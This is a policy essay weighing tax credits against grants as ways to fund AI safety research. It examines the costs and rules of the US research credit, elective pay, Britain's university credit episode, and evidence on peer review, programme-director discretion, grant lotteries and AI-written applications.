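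Surrey called such provisions tax expenditures, and since 1974 federal law has required the budget to list them. In *JCT Projects Tax Expenditures Will Be $2.3T in 2026*, the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, which campaigns for lower deficits, reports a projected total cost of $2.3 trillion for that year. The U.S. Treasury declines to give a total, because repealing one tax break can change the cost of another.

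The cost of a tax credit depends on what firms do, not on what Congress has budgeted. If a company's safety spending doubled every six months, a credit that cost $10 million in its first year would cost $160 million in its third. Congress would not have to vote for the increase, because a credit that has become law continues until it expires or Congress repeals it.

The public also learns little about who benefits from the research credit. Tax returns are confidential, and the IRS doesn't publish a list of the projects the credit supports. When the Congressional Research Service wrote its review in February 2026, the latest public breakdown of claims by company size was for 2013. In that year, corporations with receipts of at least $250 million made 14% of the claims and received 85% of the money. ARI's requirement to publish findings would give outsiders some idea of what a safety credit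 had paid for, but not how much each project cost.

The best official figures for the existing tax breaks come from the Treasury's estimates of December 2025, shown here in billions of dollars.

| Tax break | 2025 | 2026 | 2030 | Total, 2026–2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research credit | 36.1 | 36.5 | 46.0 | 476.9 |
| Research expensing | 21.7 | 47.3 | 4.4 | 129.8 |
| Orphan drug credit | 2.0 | 2.1 | 3.1 | 33.2 |

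Expensing means deducting the whole cost of research in the year the firm pays it, instead of spreading the deduction over several years. The firm pays less tax now and more later, which is partly why the annual cost falls steeply after 2026. The Joint Committee on Taxation, which makes estimates for Congress, puts the cost for 2025 to 2029 at $188.9 billion for the credit and $104.1 billion for expensing. The Treasury's annual figures for the same years add up to slightly more, at $196.0 billion and $115.9 billion.

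These numbers depend on what counts as normal taxation. For its estimate of expensing, the Treasury assumes that a normal tax system would spread research costs over five years. It also uses a second definition, under which immediate deduction is normal and the tax expenditure is zero.

The peak in 2026 has another cause. From 2022, firms had to spread their research deductions over five years. The 2025 reconciliation law restored immediate deduction and also let firms speed up deductions for research they had already done. Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2025) published a Joint Committee estimate that these retroactive breaks would be worth $67 billion to corporations in 2026. Warren is a prominent critic of the law, but her main point, that a tax break cannot encourage research that is already finished, is hard to dispute. A grant agency would find it difficult to spend money this way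 because it normally pays for work proposed in advance.

### The annual vote

An appropriated grant programme works the opposite way in most of these respects. If Congress votes $10 million for safety grants, the agency cannot spend $11 million, however many good proposals arrive. Reviewers compare the proposals before any money goes out. Federal agencies also publish the recipient and amount of each grant, so journalists and rival researchers can complain about particular awards.

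This control makes funding slower and less secure. Congress normally passes one law to authorise a programme and then votes the money separately, usually every year. In June 2026 the science committee of the House of Representatives advanced a bill to write the government's AI standards office into law and authorise its funding, as Roll Call reported in *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Even if both chambers passed the bill, the office would need a separate appropriation. That money would go to a government office rather than to outside researchers, but a new grant programme would have to go through the same two steps.

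Congress can also cut a grant programme by voting it less money the next year. Under annual votes, federal funding for research of all kinds fell from 1.86% of national income in 1964 to 0.62% in 2023, while business funding rose from 0.86% to 2.56%, according to data in the Congressional Research Service review. The 1964 federal figure is unusually high because of the space race and the Cold War.

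### The case for using the tax system

David Weisbach and Jacob Nussim rejected Surrey's approach in *The Integration of Tax and Spending Programs* (2004). They argued that the choice between paying through a tax return and paying by cheque should depend on which agency can run the programme well, since the two do not differ in principle. The tax authority is good at verifying income and expenses for millions of taxpayers and already deals with every company, but other agencies know more about particular fields.

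This is a better test than Surrey's for choosing between a credit and a grant, because most of the features he criticised are not essential to tax breaks. Congress can cap a credit. When it created a tax credit for investors in school construction bonds in 2009, it limited the bonds to $22.4 billion over two years. Congress could also require companies to disclose the credits they claim.

A safety credit does not pass the test easily, however. The IRS is equipped to check that a company paid a researcher $400,000, but not to decide whether the researcher was making a model safer or merely better. Narotzki reports that the 2025 draft of the Eyal-Cohen and Arbel plan concedes this, and warns that tax officials might need extensive retraining or outside experts. Delmotte objects more broadly that governments do not know enough to choose which investments to subsidise before the market has tested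 them. This objection applies less to a general research credit, which leaves the choice to firms, than to a safety credit, which requires officials to choose the fields. The Congressional Research Service likewise finds little evidence to guide Congress in favouring particular industries or kinds of research.

Congress could divide the work as the orphan drug credit does, with a technical agency approving projects and the IRS checking the bills. If the agency had to approve each project before the company could claim the credit, though, the credit would lose much of its advantage in speed and become something like a grant without a competition.

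Speed is a strength of tax credits. A company can start qualifying research on the day a credit takes effect, without writing a proposal or waiting for reviewers. But it has to wait until it files its tax return to get the cash, and a developer that is losing money owes no tax for the credit to reduce. Haykel suggests making the credit refundable or letting such companies sell it.

The claim that credits are stable is weaker. The research credit was temporary from 1981 until Congress made it permanent in 2015, and it expired repeatedly. It lapsed in mid-1992 partly because President George H. W. Bush vetoed two bills that would have extended it, for reasons unrelated to research. Congress usually restored the credit retroactively, but not for the year from July 1995 to June 1996. Expensing ended in 2022 and returned in 2025. Tax breaks for energy efficiency, which Arbel offers as a model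 for the credit to AI buyers, have been no more stable. The Treasury expects the credit for improvements to existing homes to cost $3.0 billion in 2026 and nothing from 2027. A ten-year safety credit would probably last longer than most grant appropriations, but developers could not count on it.

### Would a credit change what a rich company does?

Arbel defends giving frontier developers a tax credit for safety research even though they already have plenty of money. Drug companies had plenty of money too, and in his view the orphan drug credit worked by changing how they spent the next dollar. He expects a safety credit to do the same when a research director decides where to send a new team of engineers or a new cluster of chips. He points out that OpenAI promised its now disbanded safety team a fifth of its computing power but gave it only 1% to 2%, choosing to use the rest elsewhere.

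The argument holds if the credit applies to each additional dollar of research. Estimates in the Congressional Research Service review suggest that a 1% fall in the cost of research raises research spending by 1% to 4%. At those rates, a flat 25% credit for safety research would raise spending on it by 25% to 100%. At the low end, a company that had planned to spend $40 million would spend $50 million and claim $12.5 million, so the government would pay $1.25 for each extra dollar of research. At the high end, the company would spend $80 million and claim $20 million, or 50 cents per extra dollar. If Anthropic's total research compute stayed the same, the share used for safety would rise from 6% to between 7.5% and 12%.

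Those estimates come from ordinary research budgets and measure spending rather than discoveries. The Schaeffer Center's review *How Does Corporate Tax Policy Influence Innovation?* finds that research tax breaks raise spending but have a much smaller effect on innovation.

An AI race also raises the cost of additional safety research. A drug company that wants to run another trial can usually hire another clinic, but an AI developer that cannot get more chips has to take them from other work. Suppose a month on a cluster of chips costs $10 million, and the developer expects to earn $30 million by using it for capability research. If it uses the cluster for safety research instead, the credit pays $2.5 million, about 8% of the earnings it gives up.

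Arbel also thinks that developers would have no good reason to game the credit. He argues that their incentives to invest in capabilities are already saturated, so elaborate schemes to divert a modest safety subsidy would be "economically irrational", especially given the damage to their reputations. He may be right about elaborate schemes, but under ARI's rules, a company that spent $39 million last year would have a financial reason to relabel $1 million of ordinary product work as safety research, because it could then collect $10 million. Its reputation would suffer only if somebody noticed, and tax returns are confidential. Arbel and Eyal-Cohen propose audits and formal attestations to deal with this, and a credit without them would be hard to defend.

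If the saturation argument is right and developers already have all the money they can use for capabilities, the credit is unlikely to speed up the race. It will also do less to increase safety research, because money is not what limits that research either. If money is still scarce, the credit will buy more safety research, but some of the savings may go to capabilities. A credit in proportion to safety spending would also tend to favour a developer slightly more safety-conscious than its rivals, and this kind of subsidy often backfires in the race model of Jensen and colleagues.

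Arbel's case is strongest for research that needs people more than chips, since a company can hire staff without taking compute from its other projects. But the Congressional Research Service warns that firms may use the research credit to pay the same researchers more for the same work, and wages made up 70% of the spending that qualified for the credit in 2014. This risk seems serious in AI safety, which has perhaps a few hundred specialists. Until more people train in the field, frontier developers that receive a credit could increase their safety spending partly by hiring researchers away from universities and nonprofits.

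## Why tax credits miss universities and nonprofits

Universities and charities could not use a tax credit to compete for researchers, because the credit reduces income tax, which they generally owe only on side businesses unrelated to their mission. If a profitable AI lab spent $4 million on safety research that qualified for a 25% credit, it could cut its tax bill by $1 million. A university or charity that spent the same amount on the same research could generally use the credit only against tax on its side businesses, if it had any.

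| | Profitable lab | University | Charity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research spending | $4 million | $4 million | $4 million |
| Income tax before the credit | $50 million | $0 | $21,000 |
| Credit on paper | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Credit it can use | $1 million | $0 | $21,000 at most |
| Cost of the research after the credit | $3 million | $4 million | $3.98 million |

The charity in this example earned $100,000 from an unrelated business and owes 21% of that in tax. A developer that is losing money cannot use the credit either, but it can save the credit for a profitable year, while the university may never owe any tax for the credit to reduce.

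Even if Congress paid the existing research credit in cash, most AI safety research at universities and nonprofits still would not qualify. The current statute, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *§41 Credit for Increasing Research Activities*, requires the research to aim at a product or process that the claimant will sell, license or use in its business. A university team that publishes a way to detect deception in AI models, free for anyone to use, probably has no such product.

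The statute also excludes research to the extent that somebody else funds it. If grants for specific projects cover $3.5 million of the charity's $4 million in research spending, at most $500,000 qualifies, and a 25% cash credit is worth at most $125,000 instead of $1 million. General donations probably would not reduce the credit, because the exclusion covers money an organisation earns by doing particular research.

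### When one party pays and another does the work

The funded-research rule also determines who may claim the credit when a company hires outsiders to do research. This depends on who loses money if the research fails and who may use the results. The details are in a Treasury regulation, eCFR's *Qualified research for taxable years beginning before January 1, 1986*, which still governs funded research despite its title.

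When a developer hires a start-up to look for hidden flaws in a model, their contract determines who may claim the tax credit. If the developer pays a fixed fee regardless of the outcome and takes all the rights to the results, only the developer may claim it. If the developer pays only for success and the start-up may use the results in its own business, the start-up bears the risk and may claim it. If the developer pays only for success but takes all the rights, neither may claim it.

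A start-up that receives a fixed fee but keeps substantial rights can claim the credit only for what it spends beyond the fee. In the regulation's example, a firm receives $120 and spends $150, of which $126 would otherwise qualify. It can claim the credit on $6, or on $25.20 if it can document its costs well enough to spread the fee across all of them.

This rule makes a tax credit easier to combine with a prize than with a grant, because a grant counts as funding and reduces the credit, while a payment that depends on success does not. A company competing for a government prize could apparently claim the credit on its research costs and also collect the prize if it won, as long as it kept the right to use its results.

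### Buying research from outsiders

Universities and nonprofits can benefit indirectly if a company that pays tax hires them. Under the simpler version of the research credit, a company's credit is 14% of its qualifying spending above half its average for the previous three years. The table shows how much an extra $1 million of research adds to that year's credit for a company already above the threshold.

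| Who does the research | Amount that qualifies | Added credit |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own salaried staff | $1,000,000 | $140,000 |
| A nonprofit research consortium, working for at least two unrelated companies | $750,000 | $105,000 |
| An outside contractor, such as a start-up or university | $650,000 | $91,000 |
| A university doing basic research for a young company | Special rule | $145,500 |

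Basic research here means original scientific work without a specific commercial objective. A company gets a credit of 20% of its cash payments for such work above a base amount. For companies that existed in the early 1980s, the base depends partly on what they spent then. For younger companies, including the new AI developers, the base is half of the current payments. Half of the $1 million therefore earns $100,000, and the other half counts as contract research, which adds $45,500. The same rule covers payments to nonprofits whose main purpose is scientific research.

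On paper, a young AI developer gets a bigger credit for paying a university to do basic research than for doing its own research. The advantage grows over time, because spending more on ordinary research raises the threshold for the next three years. But the company still bears about 85% of the cost of work that has no specific commercial use. It must also pay in cash, so free computing time or access to its models does not count.

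A credit aimed at safety could easily be worse for outside researchers. If a 25% credit copied the 65% rule for contractors, $1 million of research would cost a developer $750,000 in-house and $837,500 from a university. Part of the gap is fair, since a contractor's fee covers overheads such as rent that a company cannot claim on its own research. Still, Congress has been more generous to energy research. Companies can count all of a payment to a university for such work, and they get a flat 20% credit on what they pay to an energy research consortium. Congress could extend both rules to safety research.

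### Who picks the question

In all these arrangements, the company that pays decides what to study. Contract research qualifies only if it is useful for the company's own products, and routine quality testing and research after commercial production begins are excluded. A university that develops a new test for a model before its release might therefore earn its client a credit. An audit of a model already on sale probably would not, and outside researchers often cannot study a model before it is on sale.

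Companies also have little reason to buy research that could embarrass them. Suppose a $1 million study would show whether a developer's main safety method fails. The developer may want to know privately, so it can find a fault before an accident. It has much less reason to pay for a public answer that could delay a launch, drive away customers or help a regulator. The research credit lowers the study's price by only 9%, which is unlikely to change the decision. A consortium gives each company less control over the research, but if all its members use the same method, none gains from publishing evidence against it.

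This argument is based on incentives, and companies do sometimes invite scrutiny. Five of them, for example, took part in METR's pilot risk assessments. But independent research matters most when a company would rather not pay for it.

Reliable figures on how much safety research takes place outside companies are hard to find. If outsiders do 20% of it, and a credit raises companies' research by 25%, the outsiders' share falls to about 17% even if they lose no staff. If companies double their research, it falls to 11%. (These increases are the two ends of the range implied by estimates of how firms respond to research credits.)

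### Paying exempt organisations in cash

The United States already pays some tax credits to organisations that owe no tax. Under the "elective pay" rules in the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, charities, universities and local governments can treat certain credits as tax they have already paid, and the IRS refunds the money. A charity that spends $100,000 on solar panels with a 30% credit can receive $30,000 in cash.

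Elective pay does not cover the research credit. TIGTA's *Inflation Reduction Act* (2024), an audit by the Treasury's tax inspectorate, lists twelve eligible credits, all for clean energy. By May 2024, a few months after the first returns could be filed, taxpayers had submitted 130 returns using elective pay or selling credits, worth almost $381 million in total. IRS staff review every property before the owner can claim a credit and aim to finish within 38 days, but hours of safety research are much harder to verify than a solar farm.

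The 2025 reconciliation law kept elective pay but cut some of the credits it pays out. According to the Congressional Research Service's *IRA Tax Credit Repeal in the FY2025 Reconciliation Law* (2025), new wind and solar projects qualify for the main credits only if they started construction before July 5, 2026 or produce electricity before 2028. PwC's *Energy credits still offer valuable opportunities for exempt organizations* (2026) adds that claimants face new restrictions on foreign ties. In August 2026 the accounting firm CLA (2026) was still advising nonprofits on how to claim elective pay, which is available only while the underlying credit exists.

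The payment also comes late. A charity claims the credit on a return it files after its tax year ends, so if it pays a researcher in January, it waits about a year or more for the money.

The 2022 law also lets companies sell their energy credits to other taxpayers. These sales came to US$21 billion in the first half of 2026, according to figures from the credit marketplace Crux reported in *US clean energy tax credit transfers up to US$21 billion* (Casey, 2026). Organisations that qualify for elective pay may not sell their credits. If Congress let universities sell a safety credit, part of the subsidy would go to the buyers, who pay less than face value. Prices also fluctuate. In September 2026, *Investment tax credit glut gives corporate buyers more leverage, report says* (Wilden, 2026) described pressure on the price of credits based on construction costs, as buyers worried about new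 federal rules.

Another option is to let charities subtract credits from payroll tax, which they pay on their employees' wages. EY's *Extending select tax credits to 501(c)(3) organizations* (2025), written for the charity association Independent Sector, estimates that doing this for six existing credits would cost $2.6 billion over ten years. The research credit is not one of the six. Payroll tax is also too small to absorb a large research credit. An employer's main share is at most 7.65% of wages, so a charity with a $3 million payroll owes no more than about $230,000, while a 25% credit on $4 million of research is worth $1 million.

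### Britain's accidental experiment

Britain once unintentionally paid a research tax credit to universities. In 2013 it introduced a credit for large companies that paid out even if the company owed no tax, which made it work more like a grant, as Jump (2015) observed in *Universities to lose lucrative R&D tax credit*. The rate was 10% of research costs at first and 11% from April 2015. Universities found that the wording did not exclude them and began to claim the credit. The chief financial officer of the University of Sheffield estimated that it was worth £3 million to £5 million a year to a typical research-intensive university, or about £100 million across the 24 Russell Group universities.

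In July 2015 the government announced that universities and charities could no longer claim the credit for spending from August 1. In a policy paper, *Corporation Tax* (2015), it explained that it had never intended them to have the credit, which was meant to encourage research by businesses. It estimated that fewer than 50 universities and charities were claiming, and forecast no effect on revenue, presumably because it had never budgeted for their claims. The ban covered their own research and research they did as subcontractors, but not the spin-out companies that commercialise their discoveries.

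The government objected that universities were outside the scheme's purpose, not that they had done poor research or abused the credit. British universities also receive public research money in other ways. A legislature that wants a safety credit to reach nonprofits would therefore have to include them deliberately and defend the cost.

### A credit with expert reviewers

In 2010 Congress set aside $1 billion for the Qualifying Therapeutic Discovery Project, a tax credit for biomedical research at companies with up to 250 employees. Companies could take the credit as cash, but only after experts had reviewed their projects. According to the IRS's *Qualifying Therapeutic Discovery Projects Basic Information* (2010), it covered up to half of a project's costs in 2009 and 2010, with a limit of $5 million per company. Because it covered costs from 2009, some of the money rewarded research that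 companies had already done.

Reviewers coordinated by the National Institutes of Health judged whether each project had a reasonable potential to produce new treatments, cut health costs or advance a cure for cancer. They had little information, because the IRS's *Qualifying Therapeutic Discovery Project and HHS' Determination Process* limited the main answers to 250 words each and banned charts. *IRS Met Requirements Concerning Qualifying Therapeutic Discovery Project Program* (2011), by the Treasury's tax inspectorate (TIGTA), found that 4,606 of 5,663 applications (81%) succeeded. The review cost a little over $1.5 million, or about $270 per application.

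Applicants asked for about $10 billion, ten times the budget. The IRS divided the money equally, with a maximum of $244,479 per project, rather than funding the best projects in full. *Revival of Tax Credit Program Depends on Job Creation and Scientific Results* (Philippidis) quotes a tax adviser who said that everyone in his business was telling clients to submit as many projects as possible. The IRS had warned applicants not to split one project into several. Companies that reviewers rejected by mistake could not appeal, because the money was already gone.

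The scheme made its first awards less than five months after applications opened. In a survey for the biotechnology industry's lobby group, most company leaders said they expected it to help their research, but this is weak evidence of what they would have done without the money. Drug Discovery and Development's *A Little Bit May Go a Long Way* (2010) reports that the scheme awarded $981 million in cash grants and $18.7 million in tax credits, so about 98% of the money went out as grants. Tax-exempt organisations could not receive the grants.

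### Is it still a credit?

A tax credit can be paid in cash without becoming a grant. Elective pay has no fixed budget, and anyone who installs qualifying solar panels gets the money, even if officials would have preferred to fund a different project. The Therapeutic Discovery scheme had a fixed budget, and experts judged each project before the government paid. It was in effect a grant programme run by the IRS. It was also crude, because reviewers could reject projects but could not give more money to better ones.

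*The Case for Tax* points out that companies claiming an ordinary credit decide for themselves whether their research qualifies, and have to prove it only if they are audited. A safety credit would probably need experts to certify the research, which would remove that freedom. Once the government has paid experts to read every proposal, it may as well let them rank the proposals.

A certified credit would still screen out some weak projects because claimants must risk their own money, but that requirement is an obstacle for nonprofits. With a 25% cash credit, a charity planning $4 million of research must raise $3 million from donors and borrow the other $1 million until the refund arrives. If the donors give the $3 million for that specific project, the funded-research rule cuts the refund to $250,000, which is 25% of the $1 million they didn't cover.

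## Experiments on how grants are awarded

A grant can reach the universities and charities that a tax credit misses, but somebody has to choose which projects to fund. Governments usually rely on peer review, in which researchers from the same field score the proposals. In the earlier example of the good project and the long shot, reviewers picked the better of two projects four times in five. Real reviewers seem to do much worse, at least when all the proposals are fairly good.

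The choice is harder in a field that has not yet settled on shared methods, measures and examples of good work. Such a field is called pre-paradigmatic, because the philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn called these shared standards a paradigm. Much of AI safety research is pre-paradigmatic. For example, competent researchers may disagree about whether interpretability could ever show that a model is safe, and have no test that would settle it. Experiments on awarding safety grants are hard to find, so most of the evidence comes from medicine and energy.

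### How far reviewers agree

*Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018) recreated the review process of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of medical research. In the study, 43 reviewers evaluated 25 real applications. They did not agree on which applications were better, or even on what score a given number of strengths and weaknesses deserved. An application's outcome seemed to depend more on which reviewers it was assigned to than on the research it proposed.

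*Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) found that discussion made reviewers on the same panel agree more, but did not bring different panels into agreement. On a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect, agreement between individual reviewers was 0.08 before the panels met. Afterwards, it was 0.67 within panels and −0.05 between them. A funder that uses only one panel would see that panel's consensus and could easily mistake it for accuracy.

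The study's main weakness is that NIH eventually funded all the applications, so reviewers had no bad ones to agree on. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee examined this problem in *Local versus global inter-rater reliability*, using 72 biomedical applications with three reviewers each. Reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between applications, was 0.37 for the whole set but low, and sometimes zero, among the best applications. A later experiment partly avoided the problem by giving 412 scientists 48 NIH applications, half of which had failed to win funding, but agreement was still low.

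Records of real decisions give a similar picture. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, collected 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and found that a single review had a reliability of 0.18 to 0.29. Extra reviewers help because their errors partly cancel out. If one review has reliability *r*, the average of *k* independent reviews has a reliability of:

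- *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

When the reliability of a single reviewer's score (*r*) is 0.2, averaging the scores of three reviewers raises it to 0.43, and it takes twelve reviewers to reach 0.75, a common standard for good reliability. The Norwegian funders would have needed between 8 and 14 reviewers per application, but on average they used between three and five.

Hesselberg and colleagues found that specialists disagreed with each other about 15% more than general panel members did, although they had expected specialists to agree more. Very little of the disagreement came from reviewers who were always out of line with their colleagues, so replacing those reviewers would not solve the problem. Some disagreement is useful, since one specialist may notice a flaw that another misses.

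Reviewers are better at rejecting weak proposals than at choosing between strong ones. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise*, pairs of reviewers agreed 81% to 82% of the time about whether a poor application deserved funding, but only 33% to 35% of the time about a top one.

### Whether scores predict results

Reviewers who often disagree could still be right on average. Li and Agha (2015) tested this with 137,215 NIH grants awarded between 1980 and 2008, comparing grants reviewed by the same committee in the same year and adjusting for each applicant's publications, earlier grants and institution. Grants with scores about 10 percentile points worse had 7% fewer publications, 15% fewer citations and 14% fewer patents. The reviewers apparently learned something from the proposals that the applicants' records did not show.

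*NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) reanalysed the 102,740 grants with scores in the top 20%, because NIH seldom funds anything lower. Within this group, scores explained only about 1% of the variation in output. If one grant produced more citations than the median and another produced fewer, the more cited grant had the better score about 54% of the time. If reviewers in the earlier example were this accurate, the projects they picked would succeed 37% of the time (0.54 × 0.6 + 0.46 × 0.1), compared with 35% for projects picked at random.

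These results are compatible, because a score that predicts little about one grant can still matter across thousands. In Fang and colleagues' figures, each percentile point of improvement was associated with about 10 more citations. A ten-point improvement would therefore correspond to about 100 more citations, compared with an average of 291 per grant in Li and Agha's data. Part of that difference may be spurious, because citation rates and competition for grants both rose over the period. Still, a large agency that ignored scores within the top 20% might lose some good research, though a safety programme that makes 30 awards a year could hardly detect the loss.

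Both analyses cover only projects that NIH funded, so they cannot show what the rejected ones would have achieved. They also measure success by citations and patents, which are poor measures for AI safety because researchers may cite a method widely for years before finding that it fails on more capable models.

The evidence is mixed on the common complaint that panels reject novel ideas. Li and Agha found that panels' scores were especially good at predicting which grants would lead to the most cited papers, which counts against the complaint. But in an experiment at a medical school, 142 researchers scored 150 proposals and marked down the most novel ones, along with those closest to their own expertise. Both findings could be true if panels recognise outstanding work when it looks familiar but reject some unfamiliar outstanding work before anyone can measure its results.

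Trattner and LaRosa (2026), in *AI exposes what grant review really measures*, describe a related problem. A panel can reasonably prefer a project that already has data and agreed measures to one that would spend its first year creating them. But if panels always do this, neglected questions stay neglected. In AI safety, a team that wants to raise a model's score on an existing deception test would have the advantage over a team that wants to find out whether the test measures deception at all, even though the second project may well be worth more.

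### Managers who can overrule reviewers

At the Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E), which funds risky energy technology for the US government, reviewers only advise, and programme directors with technical backgrounds choose the projects. *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2018) used the agency's internal review records to study these choices. Directors tended to favour proposals on which reviewers disagreed, especially if at least one was very enthusiastic.

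Suppose three reviewers score two proposals out of five, giving one 4, 4 and 4 and the other 5, 5 and 1. An agency that goes by averages funds the first, but a director with discretion can read the harsh review, decide that its objection is weak and fund the second. This discretion is valuable in a field with rival research agendas, because averaging favours proposals that no camp dislikes. For example, a supporter of AI control may give an ambitious interpretability proposal a 1 because they think the whole approach is hopeless.

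Goldstein and Kearney's evidence shows that directors took more risks, but not that those risks led to better energy technology. Li and Agha's data provide weak evidence that discretion can work. About 1% of the funded grants had scores in the bottom half, so NIH staff had probably made an exception for them. These grants did better than their scores predicted. But staff may choose less well when they select every grant than when they make a few exceptions.

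In *Funding Breakthrough Research* (2019), Azoulay, Fuchs, Goldstein and Kearney argue that the ARPA model suits research with a practical mission, on young technologies with a lot of room to improve, where good ideas are hard to fund elsewhere. Exploratory safety research meets these conditions fairly well. The model also needs expert directors who can design a programme, change a project's milestones and stop it early. A bad choice then wastes less money, because the director does not have to keep funding it for three years.

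Staffing would be the main obstacle. The people best qualified to run a safety programme can earn far more at a frontier developer, and a director on a three-year contract may hope to work at one afterwards. Concentrating power in one director also means that person's mistaken theory can shape the whole programme. A government could reduce this risk by appointing several directors with different views and giving each a separate budget.

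### Funding people instead of projects

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), an American charity, funds selected biologists for seven years at a time (five in the 1990s), lets them change direction, and tolerates disappointing early results. A standard NIH grant supports a specific project for a shorter period, and renewal depends more on how the project went.

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), in *Incentives and Creativity*, compared 73 scientists appointed by HHMI between 1993 and 1995 with 393 others who had won prestigious early-career awards and mostly relied on NIH grants. After adjusting for earlier achievements, they estimated that HHMI support raised the number of papers by 39% and the number in the top 1% by citations by 96%. HHMI scientists also published about 35% more papers that did worse than their least cited work from before their appointment. One would expect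 this pattern if freedom encourages people to take risks.

However, HHMI did not choose its scientists at random, and its selectors may have seen promise that publication records do not show. It also funds them generously, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of freedom from the effect of money.

Long, flexible awards should suit AI safety, because researchers could drop a plan without reapplying when a new model made it pointless. But a funder needs evidence of ability, and few people have a long record in safety research. Choosing by reputation would favour researchers already backed by the frontier developers or the main charitable funder. These awards are more promising for bringing in accomplished people from fields such as cryptography or statistics, since they have records that others can judge.

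### Drawing lots

Fang and colleagues suggest that reviewers identify the best 20% of applications and that the agency then choose among them at random or according to its priorities. Choosing at random, known as a partial lottery, saves reviewers the effort of making distinctions that they make badly and leaves less room for favouritism.

*Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2019) analyses grant applications as a contest. Researchers write proposals to beat their rivals, but the funder wants only the research. The model implies that when a funder supports only a few applicants, the effort wasted on proposals can be worth about as much as the research the grants pay for. If researchers also want grants for prestige or promotion, the programme can leave science worse off.

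A simpler contest shows why. Suppose *n* equally able researchers compete for a grant worth $100,000 to each of them, and each one's chance of winning equals their share of the total effort spent on proposals. Each will then spend effort worth $100,000 × (*n* − 1)/*n*². With two applicants, each spends $25,000, for a total of $50,000, or half the grant's value. With twenty, each spends only $4,750, but the total rises to $95,000.

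Now suppose that a basic proposal costs $1,000 to write and that every sound proposal enters a draw. Twenty applicants would spend only $20,000 in total. But each has a 5% chance of winning $100,000, so more people will want to enter. If nothing limits entry, applications could rise to 100, bringing the total cost back to $100,000. A lottery therefore reliably saves effort only if the funder also limits the number of applications.

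New Zealand's Health Research Council has used a lottery to award its Explorer Grants since 2013, after a panel checks that each idea is viable and potentially transformative. Liu and colleagues (2020), in *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding*, surveyed applicants and received 126 replies. Of those who replied, 63% accepted the lottery for Explorer Grants and 25% opposed it, but only 40% supported it for other kinds of grant. Most said the lottery had not changed how long they spent on their applications. These are self-reports from the 39% of applicants who replied, but they suggest that a lottery may save less effort than the theory predicts.

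Since 2022, the British Academy has used a partial lottery to award its small grants in the humanities and social sciences, which are worth up to £10,000. Experts check the quality of each proposal, and the Academy draws winners at random from those that pass. The British Academy's *‘Promising’ results from first year of innovative grant awarding trial* (2023) reported a more diverse group of winners and institutions. Interim figures in Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025) showed many more researchers from ethnic minorities applying and winning. The total number of applicants also rose significantly, as the simple model would predict, although other causes are possible. In the 2025–26 round, the Academy made 244 awards from over 1,200 applications, a success rate of 19%.

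None of this shows whether the research got better or worse. The British Academy extended the trial to 2028 partly to find out, according to its *Annual Report of the Trustees and Financial Statements* (2025). Results from small grants for historians will still be weak evidence about AI safety projects that may cost a hundred times as much.

The Swiss National Science Foundation uses chance more sparingly, drawing lots only among proposals near the cut-off that its reviewers cannot separate. It funds the clearly strong proposals and rejects the clearly weak ones. This approach fits the evidence on peer review best, because the agency still uses the differences in quality that its reviewers can detect. SmartyGrants' *Grantmaking in the AI age* lists other lottery schemes at the Volkswagen Foundation in Germany and the Austrian Science Fund.

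### When AI writes the application

Language models have made proposals easier to write. *When Excellence Stops Producing Knowledge* (2026) argues that a polished proposal used to be some evidence of serious preparation and is now much weaker evidence, although reviewers still reward polish. This could shift the advantage from people with good ideas to people who are good at using the tools.

Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Large Language Models*, looked for signs of AI writing in applications from two large American universities and in all public awards by NIH and the National Science Foundation (NSF). They compared each researcher's AI-assisted proposals with the same person's other proposals. Proposals with more AI use were closer to what the agency had recently funded. At NIH, high rather than low AI use was also associated with a success rate about 4 percentage points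 higher and, later, with 5% more publications, but with no clear increase in highly cited ones. There was no such advantage at NSF.

When Qian and colleagues had a model rewrite abstracts from 2021, the rewritten versions were about as distinctive as the originals. This suggests that the ideas themselves may be converging, rather than AI just making everyone's prose sound alike. The data cannot show that AI caused this, since researchers may use it more when their ideas are conventional. Even a modest shift towards proposals that resemble last year's grants is worrying for a pre-paradigmatic field.

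Applications are also increasing. The European Research Council received 7,710 for its 2027 grants for early-career researchers, up from 4,807 the year before, according to Research POP's *ERC Starting Grant Applications Rise by 60%* (2026). With at most 373 awards, there are about 21 applicants for each award. AI is only part of the reason for the increase, because the council also opened the competition to more researchers and received more applications from outside the European Union.

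NIH has responded by capping the number of applications each lead researcher can submit. In a notice in the Federal Register (2025), it explained that most researchers submit few applications, but that AI tools had enabled some to submit more than 40. Under the new rules, set out in UCSF's *NOT-OD-25-132 NIH Announces Proposal limits for AI and Submissions*, NIH accepts up to six applications a year from each lead researcher and will not treat text substantially developed by AI as the applicant's original ideas. NIH can easily enforce the cap, but probably not the rule on AI text.

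Some British competitions instead limit how many applications each university can submit. Salmon (2026), in *the challenges of grant assessment reform*, warns that this moves the work of selection to universities, which may be less good at it. A limit per university would also suit AI safety badly. A limit per researcher would be fairer, because a few universities have large safety groups and many have only one or two safety researchers.

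UKRI, Britain's main public research funder, wants to halve its processing times by 2031. It plans more caps, initial screening by staff, and more distributed peer review, in which applicants review one another's proposals. It will also test AI reviewers on past applications by comparing their verdicts with the decisions people made.

Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reported that CRANE, a cybersecurity research network, had used AI to reject half the proposals in a UKRI-funded call before any person read them. After a backlash, CRANE agreed to reassess all the applications, according to Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026). The backlash suggests that applicants will not easily accept rejection by an AI, however accurate it is.

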